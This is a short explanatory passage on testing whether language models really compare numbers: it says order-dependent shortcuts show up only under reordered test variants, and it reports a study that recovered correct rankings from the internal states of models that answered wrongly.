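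A shortcut instead produces errors that depend on the order of the numbers. When asked for the longest field goal, a model that always picks the first one will be right whenever the first is the longest and wrong otherwise. Repeating the same question can't reveal this, since the model gives the same answer each time. A tester needs variants that put the numbers in different orders, several tries at each variant, and a separate score for each. Errors spread evenly across the variants suggest random mistakes, while errors concentrated where the order is reversed suggest that the model isn't comparing the numbers.

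A model that consistently fails to say which number is larger may still have the information. Yuchi and colleagues could usually recover the right ranking from the internal states of models that often answered wrongly.
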